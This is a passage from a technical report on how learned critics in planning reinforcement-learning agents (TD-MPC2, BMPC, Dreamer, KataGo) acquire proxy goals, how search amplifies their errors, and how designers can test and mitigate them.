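Spieler and Behnke then tested TD-MPC2 critics on episodes played by a much stronger policy, from a related agent called BMPC that learns by imitating its own planner. A critic trained without planning substantially underestimated the returns and predicted almost the same value for every episode. One trained with planning also underestimated them, but by much less. They conclude that the agent trained without planning had never encountered the actions that lead to high returns. However, some of the gap between predicted and actual returns may not be error, because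 the critic's own policy network might earn less from those states than BMPC did.

### Bootstrapping and earlier states

Bootstrapping can spread any of these mistakes to earlier states, as it did with the overrated ramp. In the coin-and-wall example, suppose the critic also has features for the agent's distance from the wall along a corridor, and trains on one-step targets with γ = 0.99. The reward along the corridor is 0, so the target one step before the wall is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. Once the critic learns that value, the target two steps before the wall is 0.99 × 7.92 ≈ 7.84. If the estimate at the wall stays at 8, repeated training brings the value k steps away to 8 × 0.99^k.

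This stays above 2, the estimate for a lone coin, up to 137 steps from the wall. A planner would therefore head for the corridor instead of a coin just beyond its horizon, even if the wall was far outside its simulation. Someone who looked only at the end states of its plans would not see the wall and might have trouble tracing the mistake.

A critic trained on complete returns would avoid this, because each target would contain only rewards the agent had received. But complete returns vary more from one episode to the next, and they still reflect the agent's past policy. Bootstrapping also lets a critic combine experience from different trajectories. For example, the critic can learn that a street is valuable because it leads to a junction from which the robot reached the customer on another day.

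Bootstrapping also slows corrections, as it does in Dreamer. If the agent stands at the lone wall and earns nothing, halving the error there takes at least 69 rounds of one-step targets.

Lin and colleagues argue that these errors also accumulate over successive rounds of policy improvement, as the planner and the policy network diverge. They prove an upper bound on the performance gap between them. In each round, the bound multiplies the previous gap by (1 + γ^H)/(1 − γ^H), which is about 66 for γ = 0.99 and H = 3, and adds terms for the errors in the critic, the model and the search. They admit that the bound is loose. A growing upper bound does not show that the gap itself will grow, so the measured overestimates are better evidence for their argument.

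### When experience repairs the critic

Experience can correct the coin-and-wall critic completely. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in some levels, and the agent goes to the wall and earns nothing. If the designers add these wall-only states to the training data with a return of 0, the critic has to satisfy 2w_w = 0 as well as w_c + 2w_w = 10. Gradient descent then moves the weights from (2, 4) to (10, 0).

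The agent can learn this without reaching the wall. A planner takes any coin within its horizon, and training on the resulting coin-only states, which have a return of 10, gives the critic the same weights. This works only if the critic also keeps training on the old levels. The table shows what happens to the weights (2, 4) with different new data.

| New training data | Old data kept? | New weights | Lone coin | Lone wall |
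|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall alone, return 0 | Yes | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Coin alone, return 10 | Yes | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Wall alone, return 0 | No | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Coin alone, return 10 | No | (10, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Wall alone, imagined return 8 | Yes | (2, 4) | 2 | 8 |

The new states also have to be common enough. If wall-only states make up 2% of the data instead of half, gradient descent still reaches (10, 0) but takes about 15 times as many updates. If they make up 0.1%, the original weights have an average squared error of only 0.064, since the error is 8 on one state in a thousand and zero on the rest. A designer who stops training once the average falls below 0.1 would leave the critic as it was.

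*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result for policies. An agent can learn a proxy goal if its training only approximately maximizes average reward over all levels. In its grid-world experiments, goal misgeneralization occurred in agents trained on randomized levels. Training that concentrated on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return was more robust.

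The amount of contrary experience an agent needs varies considerably. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and made the region larger from one training run to the next. The agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often not in the corner itself.

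An agent cannot correct its critic if its designers have frozen the weights. It could stand at the wall for a thousand steps and replan after each one, but every plan would use the same estimates. Ngo and colleagues assume for simplicity that training stops before deployment, and many of the agents in this report work that way. Designers can also let training continue. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer, a version of Dreamer for physical robots that keeps updating its world model, actor and critic as it collects new experience.

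Training only in imagination can also preserve the mistake. Suppose the reward predictor uses the same two features and learned from the original levels. Its weights are also (2, 4), so it predicts a reward of 8 at a lone wall. If the agent imagines going there and the episode ending, the return is 8, which matches the critic's prediction. As the last row of the table shows, no amount of such data changes the critic's weights. Applying a fixed intrinsic cost to the imagined wall would correct the mistake, unless the world model added a coin.

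Training on more imagined trajectories does not solve the problem. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that random errors in a learned reward average out over many imagined trajectories, but a systematic bias remains. The proof concerns policy updates, but the same reasoning applies to a critic, because averaging its targets does not remove a bias they share. The paper also shows that an error of up to ε in each predicted reward can change the total return by as much as ε/(1 − γ), which is about 333ε at γ = 0.997.

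Dreamer 4's critic is fully exposed to this problem, whereas recorded rewards can help correct the estimates of DreamerV3's critic. However, as *R2-Dreamer* (2026) notes, DreamerV3's actor trains only on imagined trajectories, so a correction to the critic changes the agent's behaviour only through further imagined training.

Some mistakes have consequences that the agent can't undo. Suppose the delivery robot's critic overrates a shortcut along the edge of a canal. The robot might fall in and be destroyed before it could learn from the mistake. If it belonged to a fleet that shared its experience, the other robots could still learn from the accident, but that wouldn't undo an injury to a person. CoinRun agents can learn by dying because the game gives them a new level each time.

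Finally, the agent may avoid the states that would reveal the error. The robot that detours around the market never learns how quickly it could now cross it. Underestimates are especially likely to persist this way, because a planner tends to visit states its critic rates highly and avoid the rest.

Planning can also keep an agent from correcting its critic's overestimates. Lin and colleagues give an example with six states, two of them final, in which the critic overrates one of the final states. When a planner that looks one step ahead starts on the left, it always finds the route to the other final state, where it earns 10. It never visits the overrated state, so the error remains. When the agent starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse outcome. An agent that followed its critic's estimates without planning would have gone to the overrated state at once and corrected the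 error.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how the critic generalizes. If a coin is always within the planner's horizon, the planner never visits a lone wall, but its critic still recovers because the coin and the wall share the credit for the earlier returns. A critic with a separate estimate for every state would not recover, and neural networks fall between these two cases. Spieler and Behnke's results suggest that planning can also help. The critic trained with planning had smaller errors, which they attribute to the planner trying a wide variety of action sequences, some of which lead into regions the critic has underestimated.

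### Critics of world-model agents in new situations

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the CoinRun test on an agent with a world model by adding or removing a feature and measuring how the critic's estimate changes, though several have measured something related.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compared the estimates of critics trained in imagination with the returns that agents obtained. In four selected tasks, agents that learned from passively collected data consistently assigned high values even when their own trajectories earned little. This fits the idea that a critic needs feedback from the agent's own behaviour, though overestimation seemed to do less harm in one task, which involved a running quadruped. The paper also cautions that a bootstrapped critic is unlikely to match observed returns exactly, and suggests comparing predicted rewards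 with actual ones instead. Neither comparison would show which features had misled the critic.

*WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic for robot policies that follow written instructions. The critic learns to predict the next state's representation as well as the return. With the policy π0.5, replacing the ordinary critic with this one raised success in unfamiliar conditions from 49.3% to 64.4%, but only from 90.9% to 91.9% in familiar ones. With another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 77.1% to 77.9%. Learning to predict the world may therefore help a critic generalize, though the benefit varies widely. These robots do not plan, and we can't tell from the success rates what either critic had come to value.

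Other studies tested world models rather than critics. *AnyGoal* (2026) gave agents new tasks that combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways, and found that several types of world model consistently failed. For example, a model trained on pushing a T-shaped block did badly when the agent only had to move without touching the block. *Tape* (2026) changed the rules of a simple simulated world. An agent modelled on DreamerV3 succeeded in about 3.6% of trials under the new rules, compared with 18.7% for a planner with access to those rules. Because these failures can arise without any fault in the critic, a low success rate in a new environment is weak evidence that the critic has learned a proxy.

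The closest case to a robot that values ramps is in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), which describes a planning agent that drives around a track, with a reward model trained on human preferences. When the researchers changed the colours of both the road and the grass, the reward model could no longer guide the agent reliably. They think it had probably learned to associate grey with the road and green with the grass, but they did not test this separately. For small changes like this, they expect that a few more real-world examples and human preferences would usually be enough to update the models.

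## What search does to a critic's errors

A planner can make a critic's errors less or more harmful. Simulating further ahead replaces some of the critic's estimates with rewards computed from the intrinsic cost, so errors about nearby states matter less. But the planner also picks the best-scoring of many plans, and a plan can score well because the critic overrates the state where it ends.

### Errors that lookahead corrects

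Suppose the delivery robot's route passes a wheelchair ramp 40 steps from the customer's door. Without discounting, the correct value of the ramp is −40, but the critic values it at −36. When the robot reaches the ramp, every six-step plan it simulates loses 6 points, so its choice depends only on the critic's value for the end state. Waiting ends at the ramp, valued at −36. Driving on ends 34 steps from the door, which the critic correctly values at −34, so the robot drives on. If it simulated only one step, driving on would end in a state valued at −39, which is lower than −36, so it would wait at the ramp indefinitely.

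In this example, each extra step of simulation lets the robot tolerate one more point of overestimation. An 8-point error would trap it if it simulated six steps ahead, but not if it simulated ten.

Replanning also helps. Three steps before the ramp, the robot's best-scoring plan is to drive to the ramp and stop there. The plan's first action, driving forward, is still correct. When the robot reaches the ramp, its simulation extends six steps past it, so the robot keeps going. If it executed all six actions before replanning, it would wait at the ramp for three steps.

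### Choosing the plan with the largest error

Suppose the planner compares several equally good plans, and the critic's errors for their end states are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The error averages zero for a plan picked in advance, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which here is the one with the largest error. With 512 plans, the number TD-MPC2 samples in each round of its search, the largest error averages about 3.04σ. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse.

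The largest error grows slowly with the number of plans. Write M for the largest error. For any positive number t,

e^(t E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ n e^(t²σ²/2).

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The right-hand one holds because e^(tM) is at most the sum of the n corresponding terms for the individual plans, each of which averages e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives

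E[M] ≤ σ √(2 ln n).

For 512 plans, the limit is 3.53σ, somewhat above the largest error's actual average. Six rounds of 512 make 3,072 plans, and the largest of 3,072 independent errors averages only about 3.55σ.

Plans normally differ in true value as well. If their true values have a standard deviation of τ, then on average a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winning plan's lead is error and the rest is real. With σ = τ = 2 points and 512 plans, the winner appears 8.6 points better than the average plan and is really 4.3 points better. The search has still found a better plan even though its score is too high, so random errors like these are a reason to distrust the score more than the choice of plan.

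A critic that is badly wrong about one kind of place behaves differently. Suppose it has no random error, and the true values of ordinary plans again have a standard deviation of 2 points. One plan in 1,000 ends at a neighbour's ramp. Such a plan is 10 points worse than average, but the critic overrates it by 20, so the plan appears 10 points better than average. The table shows how many points better than average the chosen plan really is.

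| Plans compared | Random errors (σ = 2) | Overrated ramp | Chance of choosing the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.2 | +2.9 | 1% |
| 100 | +3.5 | +3.6 | 10% |
| 512 | +4.3 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 3,072 | +5.0 | −9.2 | 95% |

With random errors, a larger search keeps improving the choice. With the overrated ramp, a larger search helps at first and then does serious harm, because the planner almost always chooses a ramp plan if it finds one. This pattern requires a rare, large error that coincides with a bad outcome. If the ramp were on the way to the customer, choosing it would do little damage.

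### Correlated errors

The errors of real critics are correlated. All the candidate plans start from the same state, and after three steps their end states may still be similar. A neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so if it overrates one of these states, it probably overrates its neighbours by a similar amount.

The part of an error that all the plans share does not affect their ranking. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the largest of 512 errors exceeds the shared part by 3.04σ√(1 − ρ) on average. With ρ = 0.9 this is 0.96σ, less than a third of the 3.04σ for independent errors. A critic can therefore be far too optimistic overall and still rank nearby plans reasonably well.

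Correlation can also make the remaining errors more persistent. TD-MPC2 refines its search by sampling more plans near the best ones from the previous round. If each plan's error were independent, a new plan close to the best one would have an unrelated error, and much of the apparent advantage would disappear. But if the critic overrates the whole area around a ramp, the new plans look just as good and the search concentrates there.

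A critic's errors can act like a proxy goal only if they are correlated across states that share some feature. Errors that were independent from one decision to the next would nudge the robot left at one moment and right half a second later. A critic that overrates ramps pushes the robot in the same direction every time, so the robot travels steadily towards a ramp.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

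The theorem in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, introduced earlier, bounds the loss from selecting plans by predicted cost. Let g be the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans the planner considers. The chosen plan's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus g. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost, which is at most the best plan's true cost plus g. The chosen plan's true cost therefore exceeds the best plan's by at most 2g. You et al. point out that the loss can reach this limit.

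A designer who compared the following two critics for the robot by average error would pick the wrong one. The first is wrong by 1 point at every state, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. By the theorem, the robot can never lose more than 2 points on a decision with this critic. The second, from the table, is exact except that it overrates one plan in 1,000 by 20 points, so its average error is only 0.02 points. But with 3,072 plans to choose from, the robot using it nearly always heads for the ramp and ends up about 17 points worse off than with the best ordinary plan.

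The average is misleading because ramp plans make up only 0.1% of the candidates but 95% of the planner's choices. The critic's mean squared error is therefore 0.4 over all candidates and about 380 over the plans the robot carries out. In this example, the critic's training data could include every state the planner considers. You et al. prove that if some plans lead to states unlike any in the data, the average error on the data puts no limit on the error in those states.

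You et al. focus on plans that look better than they are, which they call holes, and write that only these affect the planner's loss. But their inequality also includes the critic's error on the best plan, so underrating that plan can cause loss too. The robot that took a detour around the market square lost time because its critic underrated the square, which would have happened even if it overrated no plan.

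They tested the argument on world models for the TwoRoom and Push-T tasks, with three training runs for each method. Across all runs, prediction error on recorded data had almost no rank correlation with success at planning (0.024). A score for accuracy on states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. Three Push-T models trained by the same method had prediction errors within about 8% of one another, but success rates of 78%, 84% and 92%. Within a single run, the version with the lowest error succeeded 90% of the time, while the version saved one pass through the data earlier succeeded 98% of the time.

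These planners used the distance to a goal as their cost, so the errors came from the world model rather than a critic. You et al. acknowledge that three runs are too few to establish some of the differences. They also found that choosing models by the accuracy score worked no better than choosing them by success. The experiments support the claim that average error is a poor guide, but they do not show whether the harmful errors were random or followed a recognisable feature.

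A planner can also select errors about which states are possible. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) studied agents that generate target states and then plan to reach them. Some of these targets were impossible, and most of the agents had no way to reject them. Adding a learned feasibility check improved performance considerably in several kinds of agent. Correcting the critic would not have the same effect. If the delivery robot imagined itself already at the customer's door, even a perfect critic would give that state a high value.

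### Planners that gather the critic's data

A planner that acts during training also determines which states its critic learns about. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) changed or removed parts of MuZero in control tasks, Atari games and Go on a small board. It found that planning helped most during learning, by improving both the policy's training targets and the data the agent collected. Planning alone was not enough for strong generalization. Performance results like these help show where search is useful, but they cannot identify the type of error in a value estimate.

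In the TD-MPC family, the planner's data can leave the critic's overestimates uncorrected. Lin and colleagues measured an overestimate of 746% for a humanoid on a slide task.

All four figures are relative to how well the policy network does alone, so they do not measure how much the scores overrate the plans the planner chooses. Here the policy network's training, not the planner's search, selects the overrated actions.

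TD-MPC2 may perform well on some tasks with such a critic because much of the critic's error is common to all the end states the planner compares at a given moment, so it cancels out. This is more likely than an explanation based on a theoretical result that Lin and colleagues point to, which says that planning over H steps reduces the agent's reliance on the critic's accuracy by a factor of at least γ^(H−1), compared with acting greedily. For γ = 0.99 and three steps, that factor is 0.98, so the reduction is very small.

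Their remedy trains the policy network to stay close to the planner's recorded actions, and it takes fewer than ten lines of code. The resulting agent, TD-M(PC)², overestimated far less on all four tasks. By the end of training, its average return over 13 humanoid tasks was more than double that of TD-MPC2. The average gain on seven other difficult tasks was slight, with clear improvements on three that involved a dog. In a separate test on two tasks, the agent did nearly as well when its policy network only imitated the planner and did not try to maximise the critic's estimates. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from avoiding unfamiliar actions.

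The overestimates persisted during training and appeared in an average over three runs, so they were not random errors around the right value. To find a proxy, researchers would also need to know which features of the states raised the estimates, which an average for a whole task cannot show.

BMPC, the planner-imitating agent from the previous section, addresses the opposite error, a value estimate that is too low. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* that TD-MPC2's policy network nearly matched the planner at making a simple two-legged figure run but fell far behind with a humanoid and a dog. Because the terminal value estimates the policy network's return, even a perfect estimate could be lower than the return the planner can get.

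A critic can overestimate the policy network's return and underestimate the planner's at the same time. Suppose that from some state the planner would earn 100 points and the policy network 60, and the critic predicts 90. That prediction is 50% too high for the policy network and 10% too low for the planner. This may partly explain why Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2's critic underestimated the returns of BMPC's stronger policy. When the critic was trained on data collected by planning, it was quite accurate for episodes with low returns, so most of the underestimation was in episodes with higher returns.

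Wang and colleagues also compared the score of TD-MPC2's chosen plan with the average score of the plans its policy network proposed. For the humanoid and the dog, the difference grew throughout training. They interpret this as a growing improvement from planning, but both scores come from the agent's own model and critic, so the difference would also grow if the planner found increasingly overrated plans. At least part of the improvement was real, since the planner earned much more reward in the environment than the policy network did.

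BMPC trains its policy network to imitate the planner, and trains its critic to estimate the returns of that improved policy. On seven difficult tasks, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach 90% of the final return, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. Wang and colleagues then tried using the improved policy only to propose plans, while the critic still learned from the old policy. Performance rose only when the critic learned from the improved policy, which is good evidence that the terminal values had been limiting TD-MPC2's performance. The experiment shows a mismatch between critic and planner, but it doesn't show that the critic overestimated returns or gave the planner a proxy goal.

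Imitating the planner can itself introduce errors. BMPC regularly replans from stored states to keep its policy's training targets up to date, but it never carries out these new plans. *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) notes that if such a plan exploits an error, experience may never correct the error.

EfficientTDMPC makes the score of a plan less dependent on any single estimate. It scores a six-step plan six times, stopping after one step, two steps and so on, each time adding the critic's estimate of the state it reaches, and averages the results. If the critic overrates only the last state, the error has about a sixth of its usual effect. If the plan reaches an overrated ramp at step three and waits there, the error enters four of the six scores. Averaging also makes the score rely more on the critic, because five of the six scores stop before the plan ends. With constant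 rewards and γ = 0.99, the critic's share of the score rises from 94.1% to 96.6%.

EfficientTDMPC also averages over four versions of the part of the world model that predicts the next state. It reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps. When Evers and colleagues added only the extra model versions to BMPC, a summary measure of performance throughout training rose by 10% with two versions, 22% with four and 33% with eight. Averaging works best against errors that differ between versions, so these gains suggest that some of the error was random, but they don't measure how much error the versions still shared.

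When it replans from stored states, EfficientTDMPC can also subtract a penalty for plans its models and critics disagree on. The penalty helped on tasks where an episode can end early but not on the others. To save computation, Evers and colleagues reduced the number of plans in this replanning step from 512 to 64. Performance improved slightly on four humanoid tasks and fell only slightly on four others. If the errors were independent, the reduction would lower the average largest error from about 3.0σ to 2.3σ, although 64 plans may simply have been enough.

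A September paper by Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), *Beyond Policy Alignment*, builds on TD-M(PC)² and makes three changes. The resulting agent, PL-MPC, does the following:

- It trains the critic on targets that span three steps instead of one, using recorded rewards where they are available.
- When scoring plans, it lowers the terminal value if several critics disagree about it. The reduction is at most half the standard deviation of their estimates.
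- It trains the policy network to imitate the planner's actions, with more weight on episodes that earned high returns.

The table gives average returns on five of the paper's 13 humanoid tasks. Boyalakuntla and colleagues took the TD-MPC2 results from published runs of 2 million steps and trained the other agents for 3 million.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
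| Run | 196 | 358 | 852 | 658 |
| Slide | 210 | 498 | 902 | 910 |
| Sit (hard) | 744 | 576 | 821 | 635 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 165 | 199 | 466 |
| Balance (hard) | 102 | 104 | 98 | 387 |

PL-MPC had a higher average return than TD-M(PC)² on eight of the 13 tasks and a lower one on five. Its largest gains were on the hurdle and hard balance tasks, but its returns there varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 200 and 255. Without the penalty for disagreement, its average return fell from 466 to 296 on the hurdle task and from 387 to 206 on the balance task. Without the three-step targets, its average return on the hurdle task rose to 530.

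The penalty's effect suggests that uncertain terminal values were misleading the planner on these two tasks. Boyalakuntla and colleagues caution that disagreement is only a stand-in for error, and that the critic statistics they recorded do not measure the critic's accuracy. The penalty also cannot detect an error that all the critics share. If they had all learned to overrate wheelchair ramps from the same deliveries, they might agree closely on a wrong value. The paper shows a weakness in how the planner uses uncertain estimates, but it doesn't identify a proxy goal.

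### Go positions that KataGo misjudges

KataGo is a Go program that, like AlphaZero, combines a tree search with a network that evaluates positions. It has the exact rules of the game, so errors in a learned world model can't explain its mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent's most effective method, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. The network misjudges these groups as safe, so it rates KataGo's position as winning until shortly before the capture.

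The amount of search is the number of *visits*, roughly how many positions KataGo examines before a move. With one visit, it hardly searches. The table combines results from that study and its follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the attack | Original | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 |
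| Before training against the attack | Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| May 2023, after such training | Original | 1 | 118 of 2,000 |
| May 2023, after such training | Original | 600 | 0 of 400 |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

Random errors could not produce 1,048 losses in a row. The network has a systematic error about a recognisable type of position, and search corrects little of it. Increasing the search from one visit to 4,096 saved the original version only 27 games in 1,000. This is probably because the capture lies many moves ahead. Until the search reaches it, the network misjudges the ring in the same way in every new position, and averaging those evaluations does not remove the shared error. In the follow-up study, the adversaries' win rates generally fell as KataGo searched more, though some adversaries were less affected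 than others.

The results demonstrate an exploitable weakness rather than a proxy goal. The adversary had to learn to create these positions, and its win rates are not evidence that KataGo tries to build rings against ordinary opponents. The delivery robot has no opponent steering it towards its critic's mistakes, but its planner can still find them if it searches thousands of plans for the highest terminal value.

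Training against the attack had a limited effect. The May 2023 version of KataGo beat the original adversary almost every time, but the researchers retrained the adversary and it won again, with a ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from newer attacks to the training data. After another round of retraining, the adversary used a larger, oblong ring and won more than half its games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

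## Testing what a critic values and limiting its influence

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent to beat it. The designers of a delivery robot would want to find such errors before deployment. A critic is fairly easy to test because it takes in a state and outputs a single number, but each test misses some kinds of error. Designers can also build or train the agent so that a wrong estimate does less harm.

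### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test is to change one thing in a state and measure how much the critic's estimate changes. For the robot, a tester could photograph several hundred streets, edit the wheelchair ramp out of a copy of each photo, run the critic on both versions, and average the differences.

The tester also needs to know how large the difference should be. In the coin-and-wall example, the critic with weights 2 and 4 estimates a value of 10 when the agent is next to both objects. Removing the coin lowers the estimate to 8, but the correct value is then 0. Removing the wall lowers it to 2, but the correct value is still 10. Langosco and colleagues compared images with and without a coin in this way and found that their CoinRun critic had learned to value the wall.

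The test covers only the features the tester thought to change. A tester who suspects only doorbells will miss the ramp's effect on the estimate. An edited image may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the editing itself could then cause some of the change in the estimate.

In a planner, the critic scores states that a world model has predicted. A world model trained where every entrance had a ramp might predict a ramp even after it has been removed from the image. A safer test is to edit the starting image, simulate the same actions from the original and edited versions, and compare the critic's estimates at the end.

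### Gradient attribution

Gradient attribution calculates how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly, and displays the results as a map over the image. Researchers can use it without first guessing which feature matters.

The map shows how sensitive the estimate is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes. For the coin-and-wall critic, the gradients are 2 for the coin and 4 for the wall, so the wall looks twice as important, but it contributes four times as much: 8 points against the coin's 2.

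Gradients can completely mislead someone testing a nonlinear critic. Suppose the critic outputs 10 whenever the coin and wall features add up to at least 1. At the end of a training level they add up to 3, so a slight change to either has no effect and both gradients are zero, even though the critic would still output 10 for a wall without a coin.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which attribution maps from a trained network and an untrained one looked the same. Attribution is probably most useful for suggesting which features to edit.

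### Comparing estimates with returns

A tester can also start the agent from a chosen state, let it run to the end of the episode, and compare the discounted sum of the rewards with the critic's estimate. If the intrinsic cost is fixed, it supplies the correct rewards. During the run, the agent has to follow the policy whose value the critic is meant to estimate, and this may not be the planner's policy.

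One run is seldom enough to estimate the average return from a state. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 50 points, the tester needs 100 runs to reduce the standard error of the average to 5 points. Doing that many runs is practical in a simulator but slow on a real pavement.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied a version of this test to the planner's whole score, which includes the terminal value. They measured *unroll error*, the absolute difference between that score and the return from the same trajectory in the simulator. TD-MPC2 had an error comparable to that of MR.Q, a similar agent that trains a world model but normally acts without search. But when they gave both agents the same planner, TD-MPC2 improved on nearly all the control tasks they tested, while MR.Q consistently got worse.

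The size of the error therefore didn't predict whether planning would help. An absolute error also doesn't show whether the score was too high or too low, and this one includes the world model's mistakes as well as the critic's. To look for a proxy goal, a tester would have to keep the sign of each error, replace the predicted states with real ones, and check whether the overestimates share a feature such as a nearby ramp.

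### Human concepts in AlphaZero's value estimates

McGrath and colleagues used regression to study what AlphaZero's network had learned about chess. They define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some of their concepts are simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, including mobility and king safety, come from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The researchers also wrote 116 concepts of their own.

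They first checked which concepts the network represents. The main part of the network has 20 layers, each producing 16,384 numbers. For each layer, and at many stages of training, they fitted a linear formula that predicted a concept from a limited selection of these numbers. They fitted the formulas on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. For comparison, they tried to predict the concepts from the raw board and to predict random numbers from the network.

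Many concepts were predictable. The formula explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score after ten layers, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, remained hard to predict throughout.

A network can represent a concept without using it to estimate value. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used regression to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts. Early in training, the estimate mainly followed material, meaning the pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important predictors only relatively late.

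A designer could run the same regression on the robot's critic, using distance to the door, battery charge and the presence of a ramp, but it would fail on data from the training district for the same reason the critic did. Every customer's entrance there had a ramp, so a regression that put the weight on the entrance, the ramp or any mixture of the two would fit equally well. The test data must include ramps away from the customer's entrance and entrances without ramps.

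McGrath and colleagues caution that their method measures correlation, not causation, and that the network may be using something that merely accompanies the concept. Editing positions would not always show which one the network uses, because it can be impossible to change one without changing the other. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check.

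The researchers also examined the positions where their regression's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the predicted score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for an imminent capture, because its search plays out exchanges separately. A tester could examine the robot critic's largest errors in the same way, without deciding beforehand what they might have in common.

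### Searching for overrated states

Random testing easily misses rare errors. If the critic overrates one state in 1,000, as in the earlier ramp example, a test of 300 random states has only a 26% chance of including an overrated state. But a planner with thousands of plans to compare would nearly always find one.

Testers can search for states where the critic's estimate is high but the actual return is low. They start with random streets in a simulator, measure how far each estimate exceeds the actual return, keep the worst cases, alter them slightly and repeat. They can also use the planner itself to search, which takes little compute. They let it choose plans in the simulator and measure the actual returns from the states where those plans end.

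Such a search cannot find anything the simulator leaves out, and it misses underestimates, such as the one that sent the robot around the market square. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the critic is sound, since KataGo's adversaries found new weaknesses after each round of repairs.

### Longer horizons

A longer horizon replaces more of the critic's estimate with the intrinsic cost, but it exposes the plan to more world-model error and can make good plans harder to find. Chang and colleagues show the search difficulty with a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. The only reward is at the far end of the chain. The planner has a perfect world model and critic, and tries 1,000 random action sequences.

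With a horizon of n steps, a random sequence avoids the dead end with probability 1/10^n. The planner finds at least one good sequence with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10^n)^1000.

The chance that the planner tries the right plan is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten. With a horizon of one step, the planner would almost certainly try the right action, and the perfect critic would rate it highest. Practical planners reduce this problem by using a trained policy to suggest plans, but Chang and colleagues think the problem helps explain why many of them look only three steps ahead.

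A longer horizon helps against a proxy goal only if it brings the relevant rewards into the simulation. Doubling the horizon would let the coin-and-wall planner collect coins from further away, but it would not change what the critic values. The experiments on horizon length have measured performance or overall loss, not whether the agent stops pursuing a proxy.

### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

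An *ensemble* is a set of critics that start from different random weights and learn the same task. Their estimates tend to agree on familiar states and differ on unfamiliar ones. The planner can use the lowest estimate, or it can subtract a penalty proportional to the disagreement:

average estimate − β × standard deviation of the estimates.

Both rules are pessimistic, which counteracts the planner's tendency to pick plans whose scores are too high by chance. If five critics have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest of the five estimates is on average 1.16σ below the correct value.

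Chang and colleagues blame overestimation for the harm that planning did to MR.Q. Their agent, MRS.Q, adds planning to MR.Q and takes the minimum over an ensemble of critics. Using the same settings on more than 50 tasks, it consistently improved on leading agents, both those that plan with a world model and those that do not. They conclude that reducing overestimation matters more than making the model or the critic more accurate.

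Pessimism can also penalize good states, because they can be unfamiliar too. Evers and colleagues point out that the method of Chang and colleagues can lower performance on some standard control tasks, even though it was critical on humanoid tasks. In their own tests on a walking humanoid, a penalty with β = 10 worked best and β = 30 did worse, though still better than no penalty. An ensemble also takes more computation to train and use.

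The coin-and-wall example shows why pessimism may do nothing about a proxy. Suppose five critics start with small random weights, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and learn from the original levels. Training adjusts each critic's weights only in the proportion 1 to 2, so some of the initial randomness remains. The final weights are

(2, 4) + t × (2, −1),

where t depends on the starting weights and has a standard deviation of 0.22. The critics value a lone wall at 8 − 2t and a lone coin at 2 + 2t. Both estimates have a standard deviation of 0.45, so a disagreement penalty lowers them by the same amount on average. The critics will typically still prefer the wall, whatever value of β the designer chooses. Taking the minimum of the five estimates gives about 7.5 for the wall and 1.5 for the coin.

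Neural networks can disagree more than these simple critics, and if only some members of an ensemble had learned to value the coin, their disagreement would at least warn the designer. But the studies of pessimism measured overestimation and performance, and none gave the critics a known proxy to learn.

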